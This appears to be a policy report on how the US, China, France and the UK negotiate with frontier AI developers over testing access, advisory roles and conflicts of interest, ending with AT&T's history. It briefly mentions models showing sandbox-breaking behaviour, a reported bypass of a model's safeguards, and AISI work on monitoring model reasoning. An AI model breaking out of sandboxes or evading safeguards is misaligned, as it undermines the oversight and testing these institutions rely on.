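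In late September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes a senior American official, who said the government wanted to secure American systems first and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. The request itself is therefore fairly well established, although no text of it is public.

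The official's claim of a consistent policy is harder to accept, because AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. Both statements could be true if American officials had finished with Astra before AISI tested it. Otherwise, the policy was newer or less strict than the official suggested.

It is also unclear who kept Mythos 5.1 from AISI. When Anthropic announced the model, it wrote that it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to international partners as soon as possible, according to Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*. This suggests that Anthropic wanted to include allies and was waiting for officials. It had good reason to wait, because an export order had taken two of its models off the market three months earlier.

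It is reasonable to give American testers a short head start so that the government can fix the software flaws a model finds in American systems before more people can use it to look for them. But AISI's tests also help protect Americans, because a British tester may find a dangerous behaviour that American testers missed. Delaying those tests until after a launch would make it harder to act on the results. The reported request set no deadline for the American review, so a developer could not tell AISI when it could start testing.

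The restriction seems to have been brief. On 11 October, Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026) cited a Telegraph report that the White House was reversing its decision. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that AISI then tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic released it in November. This supports the report of a reversal, but it would also fit a policy under which American officials simply tested models first.

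Australia belongs to the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing partnership with the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. Even so, in June neither its security agencies nor Australians working on AI in the United States could work with Mythos, according to Head Topics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*. Anthropic seems to have wanted a different policy. In September its head of public-sector business, Teresa Carlson, said the company's goal was for the Five Eyes community to have "the use of all its tools", FedScoop (2026) reported, but Anthropic was still keeping Mythos 5.1 inside the United States at the time.

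### How Anthropic screens foreign users now

Since October, Anthropic has run a more standard process for customers who need its models for security work. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three tiers:

| Tier | Permitted work | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking and ranking flaws | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on an organisation's systems to find weaknesses | Two weeks |
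| Specialized Access | The same for critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | None, because Anthropic reviews each applicant with the US government |

Anthropic does not reserve any tier for Americans in its published requirements. It accepts national identity cards as well as American documents, and for penetration testers it accepts CHECK, a British government accreditation. Foreign customers therefore have a written procedure, which they did not have in June.

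The US government still has a role in the most sensitive cases. Suppose a European grid operator wants to use Mythos for an authorised attack on its own control systems and the Red Team tier is not enough. American officials would help review its application, and Anthropic does not explain what they look for or whether they can refuse. Applicants must also detail the work they cannot do in the Red Team tier, so the operator may have to describe weaknesses in its national grid to a foreign government.

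### Whether conditions keep allies close

Supporters of conditions argue that the United States can share more with allies if it controls how they use the technology. An ally that accepts common security rules reduces the risk of leaks for everyone. David Wroe of Good Ancestors, an Australian organisation, told Head Topics that Australia wanted to be first in line but that he understood why the American government and companies were careful.

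Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, wants to give the closest allies priority within such a system. She argued for a unified "Western stack" and thought the administration was wrong to withhold Mythos from the Five Eyes. Her proposal would keep the controls but tell allies in advance how they would be treated, much as the Diffusion Rule would have done for chips. The administration had dropped that rule partly because it offended second-tier countries. Thirteen months later, its order against Anthropic gave no special treatment even to first-tier countries.

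The opposing argument is that an ally will not depend on a supplier that another government can switch off overnight. Four days after the June order, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) said the order had confirmed some of Europe's worst fears about an American "kill switch". The French AI and Digital Council, an official advisory body, had already responded to the order in *Dependence Day?* (2026) by calling for more European digital autonomy. It saw the order as a further step towards making such cut-offs normal.

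So far, though, allies have mostly stayed with American developers. The EU kept negotiating for three months and got access to Mythos 5 when it could. Britain played down the September request and continued to work with American developers. No allied government is known to have replaced a restricted American model with a Chinese one. This is probably partly because nothing else did the same job as Mythos, and that advantage could shrink.

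Foreign customers already have a Chinese alternative for some work. When Anthropic tested other models on the flaws described in Amazon's June report, Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was among those that found them. A foreign company that lost access to Fable 5 that month could have used Kimi for such routine checking. An ally with more demanding needs would have had to wait, or pay to develop its own model, which might be worse for years.

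China's response to chip controls is the clearest evidence of a buyer turning to domestic products. According to Tom's Hardware, the Chinese government restricted purchases of the H20 because the chip wasn't enough better than domestic ones to justify relying on American chips. China has more reason than any ally to distrust American suppliers, so its example probably overstates the risk. But an ally makes the same calculation, and will accept conditions as long as the American product is much better than what it could get elsewhere.

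Allies may gain bargaining power as developers look abroad for electricity and land. Anthropic is considering a handful of countries, including Australia, as a second location for data centres that train its models. If it builds in Australia, the government there could ask for guaranteed access to the models in return for land and electricity.

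## Company people in government, and official advisory bodies

In most of these negotiations, the developer knows far more about its models than the officials do. The US government has tried to close that gap by bringing in people from the industry, in three roles that are easy to confuse. Advisers give opinions but do not make the decisions, while part-time officials help make them. Company employees who hold a public commission, such as reserve officers, work for the government on some days and for the company on the rest.

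### The rules for each role

| Role | Main rules | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | The Federal Advisory Committee Act covers the committee, and conflict-of-interest law covers members whom the government appoints as employees | The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology |
| Part-time official | Conflict-of-interest law, usually as a special government employee | David Sacks as White House AI and crypto adviser |
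| Company employee with a commission | Military law, and conflict-of-interest law while on duty | The Army Reserve's Detachment 201 |

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 covers groups but not individual advisers. It applies when the President or an agency sets up or uses a committee to get advice and at least one member is not a regular federal employee. The committee needs a written charter and a balanced membership. It must announce its meetings, generally hold them in public and let people inspect its papers. The Department of War's *Science, Technology and Innovation Board Charter*, a typical example, cites the Act and asks the board for "independent advice and recommendations". Subcommittees can still do much of the drafting in private if they report to the full committee.

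The main conflict-of-interest statute, 18 U.S.C. § 208, makes it a crime for executive branch officials to take part personally and substantially in a "particular matter" that affects their own financial interests. The interests of a spouse, a minor child or an outside employer count too. A licence for one company or a rule aimed at one industry is a particular matter, but a very broad policy is not. The President and Vice President are exempt.

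A special government employee is someone the government expects to work no more than 130 days in any 365-day period, with or without pay. Special government employees can keep an outside job but must obey § 208. The government appoints some committee members as special government employees. Others represent an interest group, and § 208 does not apply to them because they are not employees.

The official who appointed someone can waive § 208 in advance by finding that the financial interest is too small to affect the appointee's integrity. For a special government employee on an advisory committee, the official can instead find that the need for the person's services outweighs the potential conflict. A standing exemption also covers committee members whose employer is affected only as one of many. An engineer at a chipmaker could use it to help write advice on chip rules, but not to advise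 on her employer's own export licence. The exemption does not cover shares in the employer, so a senior executive will often need a waiver as well.

### The AI Safety and Security Board

The Department of Homeland Security announced the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board in April 2024 to advise it on AI in critical infrastructure. The board's 22 members included Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and the heads of Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, along with academics, civil rights leaders and elected officials. In November 2024 the department published a voluntary framework, developed with the board, that sets out what developers, cloud providers and infrastructure operators should each do to make AI safe.

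In January 2025 the new administration ended all memberships on the department's advisory committees. The board had lasted about nine months, and its framework was not binding. The companies had gained regular access to the secretary, who chaired the board, but that access depended on who held the office.

### David Sacks

Sacks, a venture capitalist, became the White House's AI and crypto "czar" in January 2025 as a special government employee. He helped make policy and helped present the AI Action Plan that July. He also remained a partner in his investment firm, Craft Ventures.

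The White House counsel gave Sacks two waivers, one for digital assets and one that let him work on AI. According to the digital assets waiver, dated 5 March 2025, he and his firm had sold more than $200 million of crypto-related holdings, of which at least $85 million was his own. In November 2025 the New York Times counted at least 449 investments with ties to AI that he still held directly or through his firm. Sacks denied that he had a conflict of interest.

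A valid waiver lets an official take part without breaking § 208, but it does not show that his investments had no influence on him. The public can obtain copies of waivers, but Sacks's filings did not give the value of his remaining AI stakes, so outsiders could not check the judgment that they were too small to matter.

Sacks left the post when his time as a special government employee ran out, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* The limit counts days worked, so he could stay for about 14 months. He then became co-chair of the President's science council.

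### The President's science council

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) is an advisory committee under the 1972 Act. Under President Biden, it did some of its AI work in public. At an April 2024 meeting, the mathematician Terence Tao described a report on AI in scientific research that an executive order had requested, according to the published minutes (PCAST, 2025).

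President Trump's council draws much more heavily on technology companies. The 13 members he named in March 2026 included Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Larry Ellison of Oracle and the Google co-founder Sergey Brin, but nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic.

In October the administration asked this council to evaluate AI risk in three areas, including "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). Sacks was to lead the study, which would draw on experts including Nobel laureates, according to Asianet Newsable. Zuckerberg and Huang had signed the White House Accord two weeks earlier. If they take part, they will advise on how far the government should hold their own companies to account. They could also recommend duties that weigh more on OpenAI and Anthropic than on Meta or Nvidia. Section 208 might not stop them, because a general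 study of AI risk may be too broad to count as a particular matter.

### Detachment 201

On 13 June 2025 the Army swore in four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve. They were Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defence software company Palantir; Andrew Bosworth, chief technology officer of Meta; Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer; and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief who was advising the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. Their unit, Detachment 201, was to advise the Army on adopting new technology. Each would serve about 120 hours a year.

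Army officials said the four would stay out of projects that could profit them or their employers. By law, a reserve officer on active duty solely for training counts as a special government employee, so § 208 applies. If Weil had reviewed a bid from OpenAI on a duty day, he would have needed a waiver or risked prosecution. It would be harder to police how he used what he learned about the Army's plans once he went back to work at OpenAI.

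The timing of later contracts is weak evidence that the officers' commissions influenced them. The Pentagon published the notice of its AI contract with OpenAI three days after the ceremony, but Anthropic, Google and xAI got similar contracts without having an executive in the unit. Seven weeks after the ceremony, the Army announced an agreement with Palantir worth up to $10 billion over ten years. The agreement combined 75 existing contracts, so Palantir was already a major supplier, and Sankar's commission probably made little difference. A published list of each officer's recusals would allow a better check than the timing of contracts.

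### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026. It reports to him and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton chairs it, and the reported charter names three vice chairs:

- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the FTC;
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic;
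- Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management.

Hindustan Times reported that Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are also members, and that Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice are "external participants". *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also names Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

The force's name follows Executive Order 14434, which President Trump signed on 29 September. It tells agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official documents other than statutes, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). Marine Corps guidance says the new term covers the same technologies as the legal definition of AI and changes no rules. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026)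 reported that the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office became the Super Intelligence Office in November. CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Statutes still say "artificial intelligence", so anyone searching federal records now needs both terms.

Public knowledge of the charter comes from a copy described by the Wall Street Journal and Politico, according to UA.News' *Trump announces US Super Intelligence Force*. The charter gives the force 120 days to report on AI risks, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of too much regulation. The force is also meant to consider whether the law should require developers to tell the government about security breaches, hacks and bypassed safeguards.

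The force adopted its charter at its first meeting, on 15 October. Its report is due on 12 February 2027, counting from that day. The White House said the force itself was set up for 120 days, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Unless it is extended, the force will expire 12 days after the Accord's signatories are due to have minimum internal standards in place.

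Members divided the work among four groups. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, lead the group carrying out the Accord. Michael is responsible for incident reporting, Kupor for critical infrastructure, and Ferguson for law enforcement.

The 1972 Act probably does not apply to the force. It exempts groups made up entirely of regular federal officials, and in a 2005 case about Vice President Cheney's energy task force, the D.C. Circuit held that outsiders count as members only if they have a vote or a veto. It is not publicly known whether Sacks or Rice has either. If neither does, the force can meet in private with anyone, and the public gets only the White House's summary.

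Before the first meeting, the leaders warned AI companies that delayed notification and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Members did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, according to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. On 12 November, they discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and other critical sectors to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences (CNA, *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*). By mid-November, the administration had announced no reporting requirement (IBTimes UK, *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*). The most concrete result so far is the set of deadlines that officials and the Accord's signatories agreed on 3 December. No report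 from the force or from PCAST's risk study is known.

CNA described the force as "a group of advisers", which understates its members' power. No published document authorizes the force to enforce the Accord, but Ferguson's agency is investigating several of the companies. The Justice Department has its own AI task force, which is its main contact with Clayton's group. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), prosecutors should notify the department's task force, when it asks, before they seek charges or settle a case involving AI. Officials who negotiate with a developer over its pledges could therefore learn about a case against it and comment before prosecutors decide.

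Michael has a different kind of conflict. He is designing the system through which developers would report their failures, while the Pentagon is in court defending its designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, which he recommended. If Anthropic reported that one of its models had behaved unexpectedly, the Pentagon could cite the report as proof that the model was unreliable. Section 208 does not address this conflict because it covers officials' financial interests, not their agencies' disputes. A rule sending the reports to another agency and barring their use in procurement would help.

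### Whether advice changed a decision

A seat on a committee shows that someone had access to officials, but not that they influenced a decision. Showing influence would require a record of what officials intended beforehand, the advice itself, and a later decision closer to the advice than the original plan was. It would also require evidence that the advice, rather than something else, caused the change. For example, an official might cite the advice, or the decision might include a detail that nobody else had proposed.

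No advisory body described here is known to meet that standard. The Homeland Security board helped write a framework, but there is no public draft from before it became involved. Detachment 201's advice is not public. Officials negotiated the December deadlines directly with the companies. Sacks was a decision-maker himself. He opposed the AI Diffusion Rule before the government dropped it, but so did Nvidia and several allies.

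The closest case involves Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Officials had let Anthropic release Fable 5, but they demanded its withdrawal the day after he told them about a way around its safeguards. The timing is strong evidence that information from companies changed the decision, but Jassy may not have been decisive, because other companies also called and the NSA already wanted controls. He sat on no committee and was not an official, so neither the 1972 Act nor § 208 applied to him, and the rules on advisers would not have made the conversation public.

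### Expertise and conflicts of interest

The best argument for using company people is that the government has too few experts of its own. The Associated Press reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) that the renamed CAISI receives $10 million a year, has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research. Two unnamed former officials said the White House had recently asked CAISI staff to report informally to a White House office. An outside executive can tell officials within an hour that a proposed test would not work. If the government excluded everyone with a financial interest in AI, it would lose many of the people who have built frontier models.

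The force's vice chairs know how investors and fast-growing companies respond to incentives. Kupor was a managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Michael was a senior executive at Uber, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. Neither job involved training models.

Critics worry more about which options officials get to hear than about bribery. An adviser from a large developer may sincerely believe that audits work better than licences, and may never suggest a rule that would hurt his company. Disclosure and recusal do little about this, since he has not lied or taken part in decisions about his employer's contract. A balanced committee helps if some members know enough to disagree with him.

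Clayton expects oversight to develop through dialogue, and has pointed to how the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which he once chaired, worked out risk models with the financial industry. The history of those models offers evidence for and against this approach. In 2004 the SEC let the largest investment banks calculate their capital needs with their own models, under a voluntary programme. It ended the programme in September 2008, after Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers collapsed. In the Federal Reserve's later stress tests, banks supply the data but the Fed runs its own models. Under a similar arrangement for AI, government testers would use developers' information and technical help but reach their own conclusions, which would require a much stronger CAISI than the present one.

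## How China, France and the United Kingdom deal with AI developers

China, France and the United Kingdom also negotiate with AI developers, but from different positions. The Chinese state has wide powers over companies that it wants to keep innovating. France has one leading developer, Mistral, and wants it to succeed. The UK wants to test models controlled mostly by American companies. In each case it matters what the state gives, what it asks for, how much of this is in writing and whether the company can refuse.

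### Guidance to Chinese companies

Chinese regulators often tell a company what they want without issuing a formal order. They may summon its executives to a *yuetan*, or regulatory talk. They may also use "window guidance", in which officials convey their wishes in a call or a meeting and may put nothing in writing. The central bank developed this practice to steer banks' lending.

Refusing is risky because the company will need the same officials' approval for other things. Since August 2023, for example, many developers of AI services for the Chinese public have had to carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* lists other ways the government can influence companies, including cybersecurity reviews, state purchasing and the allocation of computing power. Because Beijing can steer laboratories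 in these ways, it has less need to take them over.

The Cairo Review also points out that this control has a limit, because a nationalised laboratory that lost its best researchers could fall behind even with privileged access to state computing power. The state therefore has something to lose if it pushes developers too hard, which may give the most successful ones some room to negotiate.

Chinese officials give companies help as well as instructions. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that local governments in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia had cut electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that ran on Chinese chips. ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies had complained that these chips used more power than Nvidia's. The subsidy made it cheaper for them to use Chinese chips, as officials wanted them to.

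### Special management shares

A special management share is a small stake, usually 1%, that a state-backed investor buys in a technology company or its subsidiary. The stake carries few votes, so the investor's influence comes from additional rights, such as a board seat or a veto. The Communist Party leadership proposed these shares for state media companies in 2013, and the internet regulator's 2017 rules on online news extended the idea to other news platforms.

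Weibo, a social media company listed in New York, had to describe the terms of the state's stake to investors. In 2020 a state-backed company paid about 10.7 million yuan for 1% of one of Weibo's Chinese operating companies. The buyer got one of three board seats and vetoes over certain decisions on content and future fundraising.

State-backed investors later bought 1% stakes in subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba, which both develop leading Chinese AI models. At the ByteDance subsidiary, the investor appointed one of three directors in 2021. TikTok, which ByteDance owned, said such arrangements were common for Chinese news and information platforms and had no effect on its business abroad. American politicians were trying to ban TikTok at the time, so it had an obvious interest in saying this.

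These shares are in media and information businesses, and there is no public evidence that they give the state a say in how the parent companies build AI models. None of these cases involves DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose R1 model drew worldwide attention in January 2025.

### Staff travel, foreign investment and chips

Officials have reportedly given DeepSeek informal instructions on all three subjects. In March 2025 The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had handed over their passports and that officials in Zhejiang, the company's home province, were screening potential investors before they could meet its leaders.

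Travel limits seem to have tightened since then. In 2025 Chinese authorities advised top AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. By May 2026 some founders, researchers and executives at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed approval before any trip abroad. Officials selected them for their importance to the country, not just their seniority or employer. In September, The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026) reported that the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips.

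Both 2026 articles come from Bloomberg and rely on unnamed people, so they count as one source. China's industry ministry did not respond to either. The reports are plausible because Beijing has long restricted travel by nuclear scientists and executives of state firms. The Business Times describes separate rules, in force since 15 September, for banning people from leaving the country over potential violations of technological security. It is unclear how many AI staff need approval or whether they can appeal against a refusal.

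On foreign investment, the main case of 2026 is Manus, an AI company that started in China and moved to Singapore. Meta bought it for $2 billion, and Beijing demanded that Meta undo the purchase. Chinese authorities barred two Manus co-founders from leaving the country while they investigated, according to a Financial Times report cited by The Straits Times. Beijing then moved to limit American investment in sensitive technology firms. The company's move to Singapore did not prevent Chinese officials from acting against its founders and its sale. The demand to undo the deal is better documented than the travel restrictions, because Bloomberg reports it as established fact.

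DeepSeek seems to have had more freedom in choosing chips. After DeepSeek released R1, officials encouraged it to train its next model on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, the Financial Times reported in August 2025. Training kept running into technical problems, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training and used Huawei's to run the finished model. Officials were firmer with ByteDance and Alibaba. In September they told both companies to stop testing and ordering a chip that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market, according to the same newspaper.

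In January 2026 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources as the Financial Times had, that DeepSeek had conditional approval to buy Nvidia's more powerful H200. President Trump later said that Beijing had broadly refused to let Chinese companies buy the H200 because "they want to develop their own", as quoted in Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*. Trump had approved the sales, so he had a reason to blame Beijing if few took place. Both accounts could be true if the conditions were strict enough to deter buyers.

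### French support for Mistral

Three French researchers founded Mistral in Paris in 2023. Bpifrance, the state investment bank, has bought shares in it alongside private investors, including in a September 2025 funding round that raised €1.7 billion and valued the company at €11.7 billion. The Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML provided €1.3 billion of this, and Bpifrance and the other investors provided about €400 million. Bpifrance, Mistral, Nvidia and the Emirati fund MGX are also partners in a planned data centre campus near Paris.

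The French state is also a Mistral customer. In January 2026 the armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement that lets all the armed forces, and public bodies such as the atomic energy commission, use Mistral's models and services. A framework agreement sets the terms for later orders, so, like the Pentagon's ceilings, it does not show how much the ministry will spend. The ministry said the models would run on French infrastructure, which protects its access from being cut off by a foreign government. It is not publicly known whether Mistral kept any limits on military use like those Anthropic insisted on.

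President Macron has promoted the company personally. In a television interview in February 2025 he urged people to download Mistral's chatbot instead of ChatGPT.

The French government mainly wants Mistral to remain an independent European supplier. It can block a foreign takeover, because foreign investors need the economy minister's permission to take control of French companies in sensitive technologies, including AI. Mistral can still refuse an offer from the state more easily than a Chinese developer could, since most of its money comes from private investors, many of them American. But the government might be less willing to argue in Brussels for a company that turned down the armed forces.

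### Whether French backing changed EU rules

France argued for Mistral's position while the EU was drafting its AI Act. In June 2023, the European Parliament voted for binding duties on all foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products are built. By October, Spain, which was chairing the talks among member states, was working on a version with heavier duties for the most powerful models. In November, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers follow codes of conduct instead, with no penalties at first.

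Mistral wanted the EU to regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying models. One of its advisers and shareholders, Cédric O, had been France's digital minister until 2022. His contacts may have helped the company get a hearing, but Germany had its own developer, Aleph Alpha, and its own reasons to support the proposal.

The December 2023 agreement was much closer to the Spanish version. Developers of general-purpose models have binding duties, such as publishing a summary of their training data. If training a model took more than 10²⁵ calculations, the law presumes that it poses a systemic risk, and its developer must also test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. France did not get what it had asked for, and days later Macron complained that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced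 or invented.

France did better on the details. Developers who publish a model's weights under an open licence are exempt from some documentation duties, unless the model poses a systemic risk. The exemption suited Mistral, which had published the weights of its early models, all of them far below the threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations. But open-source groups had also lobbied for the exemption, and Spain had been working on tiers before the French proposal. French pressure may have made these terms more generous, but the evidence does not show by how much.

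In February 2024, weeks after member states approved the text, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which also invested €15 million. Some members of the European Parliament were angry, because they had heard that lighter rules were needed to protect an independent European company. The deal weakened the case for writing rules around one firm's prospects, though it did not prove the argument insincere, since Mistral still needed money and customers.

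The EU later revised the Act. In July 2025 Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, and other European executives called for a two-year pause. On 18 November France and Germany called for a 12-month delay to the duties on high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit decisions. The European Commission proposed a longer delay the next day, and the EU has since adopted one.

This time the outcome was close to what France wanted, but it is hard to attribute to France because drafts of the Commission's plan had leaked earlier that month, and the American government and many large companies had also been pressing for changes. The delay left the duties on general-purpose models in place, so it helped some of Mistral's customers more than Mistral as a model developer.

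### The British memoranda

Britain has published more of its agreements. Its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) released memoranda with three leading developers in 2025, each a few pages long.

DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) covers work on online public services and continued research with AISI, the government's model-testing institute. It also mentions informing British policy with Anthropic's data on how people use its models. In July, DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) added infrastructure, including OpenAI's possible participation in AI Growth Zones, areas the government has set aside for data centres. It lists most of its specific proposals as things the partnership "may include".

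The two sides made a firmer commitment in December in DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025). Google DeepMind is to give AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models" and British scientists priority access to its scientific tools. The memorandum lasts 36 months. None of the three offers a developer lighter regulation.

All three texts are "voluntary, not legally binding, and without prejudice to" binding agreements. The Google DeepMind text also rules out any financial commitment and states that taking part will "neither advantage nor disadvantage" the company in future competitions for contracts.

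A later contract shows that cooperation and purchasing are hard to keep separate. DSIT chose Anthropic to help build and test an AI assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, starting with help for job seekers. Anthropic wrote that the project built on its memorandum with DSIT and that the two had been collaborating on public services since signing it. The memorandum could have given Anthropic an advantage without promising one, because a rival without that joint work would have known less about what the department needed. This does not show that DSIT broke its procurement rules.

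The government also supports British companies directly. In June 2026, a minister told the House of Lords that the government was investing £1.6 billion in the country's own AI capabilities, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Of this, £500 million was for British AI firms and £1.1 billion was for a hardware plan.

### Testing access without a statute

AISI published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model, and no other government body outside the United States had access for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). In the Lords debate on 16 June, the minister said AISI also had access to Fable before its release.

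In return for this access, developers get testing by AISI specialists, who can find dangerous behaviour that the developers have missed. A favourable result from a government tester is also more convincing than a company's own. The AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes a separate research memorandum under which AISI and Google DeepMind share data and ideas and publish papers together. Their first projects include monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they answer. In October 2026 the government promised AISI another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

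The US request in September 2026 to withhold new models from AISI showed that AISI may need Washington's consent as well as the developer's. British ministers responded by negotiating with both. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said the government had worked for weeks "to retain access", according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. The talks included meetings at the United Nations and a gathering of developers that the King hosted in Scotland.

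On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He accepted that a country relying on other people's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", as quoted in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Google's memorandum may have made access to Argon easier, but the reported American request named only OpenAI and Anthropic. The US government has therefore not yet openly opposed the promise of priority access.

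Ministers could have sought a legal power earlier. In July 2025 an MP asked whether AISI would get statutory powers, and the minister Feryal Clark replied that most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). That approach puts the duties mainly on those who use a model, for example in a hospital or a bank, and gives testers no right to see it before release.

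Pressure for a law has grown since then. In November 2026 a House of Commons committee listed the lack of statutory access to models as one of ten weaknesses in British safeguards, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The committee wanted AISI to provide the technical evidence and a separate regulator to be able to delay or prohibit a model's deployment. In October the government had announced plans for stronger protections, but Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, said they contained "no obligation on AI developers", according to IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. At the start of December, Prime Minister Andy Burnham was still asking companies to be transparent and to work with AISI, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

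A British statute would help most when a developer is reluctant to have its model tested and the US government is neutral. Britain could then make testing a condition of selling the model there, and the developer would have to weigh the delay against the value of the British market. The statute would help much less if American export law prohibited the developer from sharing the model, because the developer could obey both governments only by staying out of Britain.

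### The five tests in three countries

The entries for China are less certain than the others, because much of the evidence about its guidance to developers comes from unnamed sources.

| | China | France | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Some share terms and filing rules are public, but guidance on travel and chips is not | Investments and the military agreement are public, but not their full terms | The memoranda are public, but not the detailed testing terms |
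| Enforcement | Officials can refuse approvals or stop people from travelling | Contracts bind both sides, but political support does not | Neither side can enforce the memoranda, and developers can withhold models |
| Review | Oral guidance gives a court little to examine | Courts can hear contract disputes | Rivals can challenge contract awards, but there is no right of access for AISI to enforce |
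| Generality | Officials select individual companies and people | Support is concentrated on Mistral | Several large developers have similar memoranda, with different promises |
| Exchange | Subsidies and approvals, in return for keeping staff and technology in China and using Chinese chips | Capital, orders and political support, in return for an independent French supplier | Research, expertise and possible public-sector work, in return for early access and information |

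## American telephone companies and the state, 1913 to 2008

For most of the twentieth century, the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) ran the main telephone network in the United States. Its group of companies, the Bell System, included local exchanges, long-distance lines, the equipment maker Western Electric and the research centre Bell Labs. In most other countries a state post office ran the telephones, but the US federal government left them in private hands and bargained with the owner. AT&T's history is therefore the longest American record of the state treating a private firm as essential.

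### The Kingsbury Commitment

After AT&T's original patents began to expire in 1893, thousands of independent companies started up, and by 1907 AT&T's market share had fallen from 95% to 49% (Pai, 2013, *Remarks of FCC Commissioner Ajit Pai at TechFreedom's Forum*). Theodore Vail, who became the company's president that year, began buying competitors, and the independents complained to the Justice Department. In 1912 the attorney general asked AT&T to put off its pending purchases until after the presidential election, and the company agreed (Janson and Yoo, 2013, *The Wires Go to War*).

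Under President Woodrow Wilson the company faced two larger threats. The Justice Department had brought an antitrust case in Oregon, and Postmaster General Albert Burleson wanted the government to own the telephone and telegraph networks. On 19 December 1913 an AT&T vice president, Nathan Kingsbury, wrote to the attorney general with three promises:

1. AT&T would sell its stake in the telegraph company Western Union, which Broadband Breakfast's *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition. AT&T Got 98% of Long Distance* puts at roughly 30%.
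2. It would stop buying telephone companies that competed with it.
3. It would let independent companies connect to its long-distance lines.

In return, AT&T kept the telephone companies it had already bought. The Supreme Court had upheld the break-up of Standard Oil two years earlier, and the Justice Department now gave up the chance to seek the same for AT&T. This forbearance was unusually public. AT&T's promises also reduced President Wilson's interest in nationalisation, according to Janson and Yoo. In a letter to his attorney general that day, Wilson found it "very gratifying that the company should thus volunteer" (Wilson, 1913, *Woodrow Wilson to James Clark McReynolds*), although AT&T had made the promises while facing a lawsuit.

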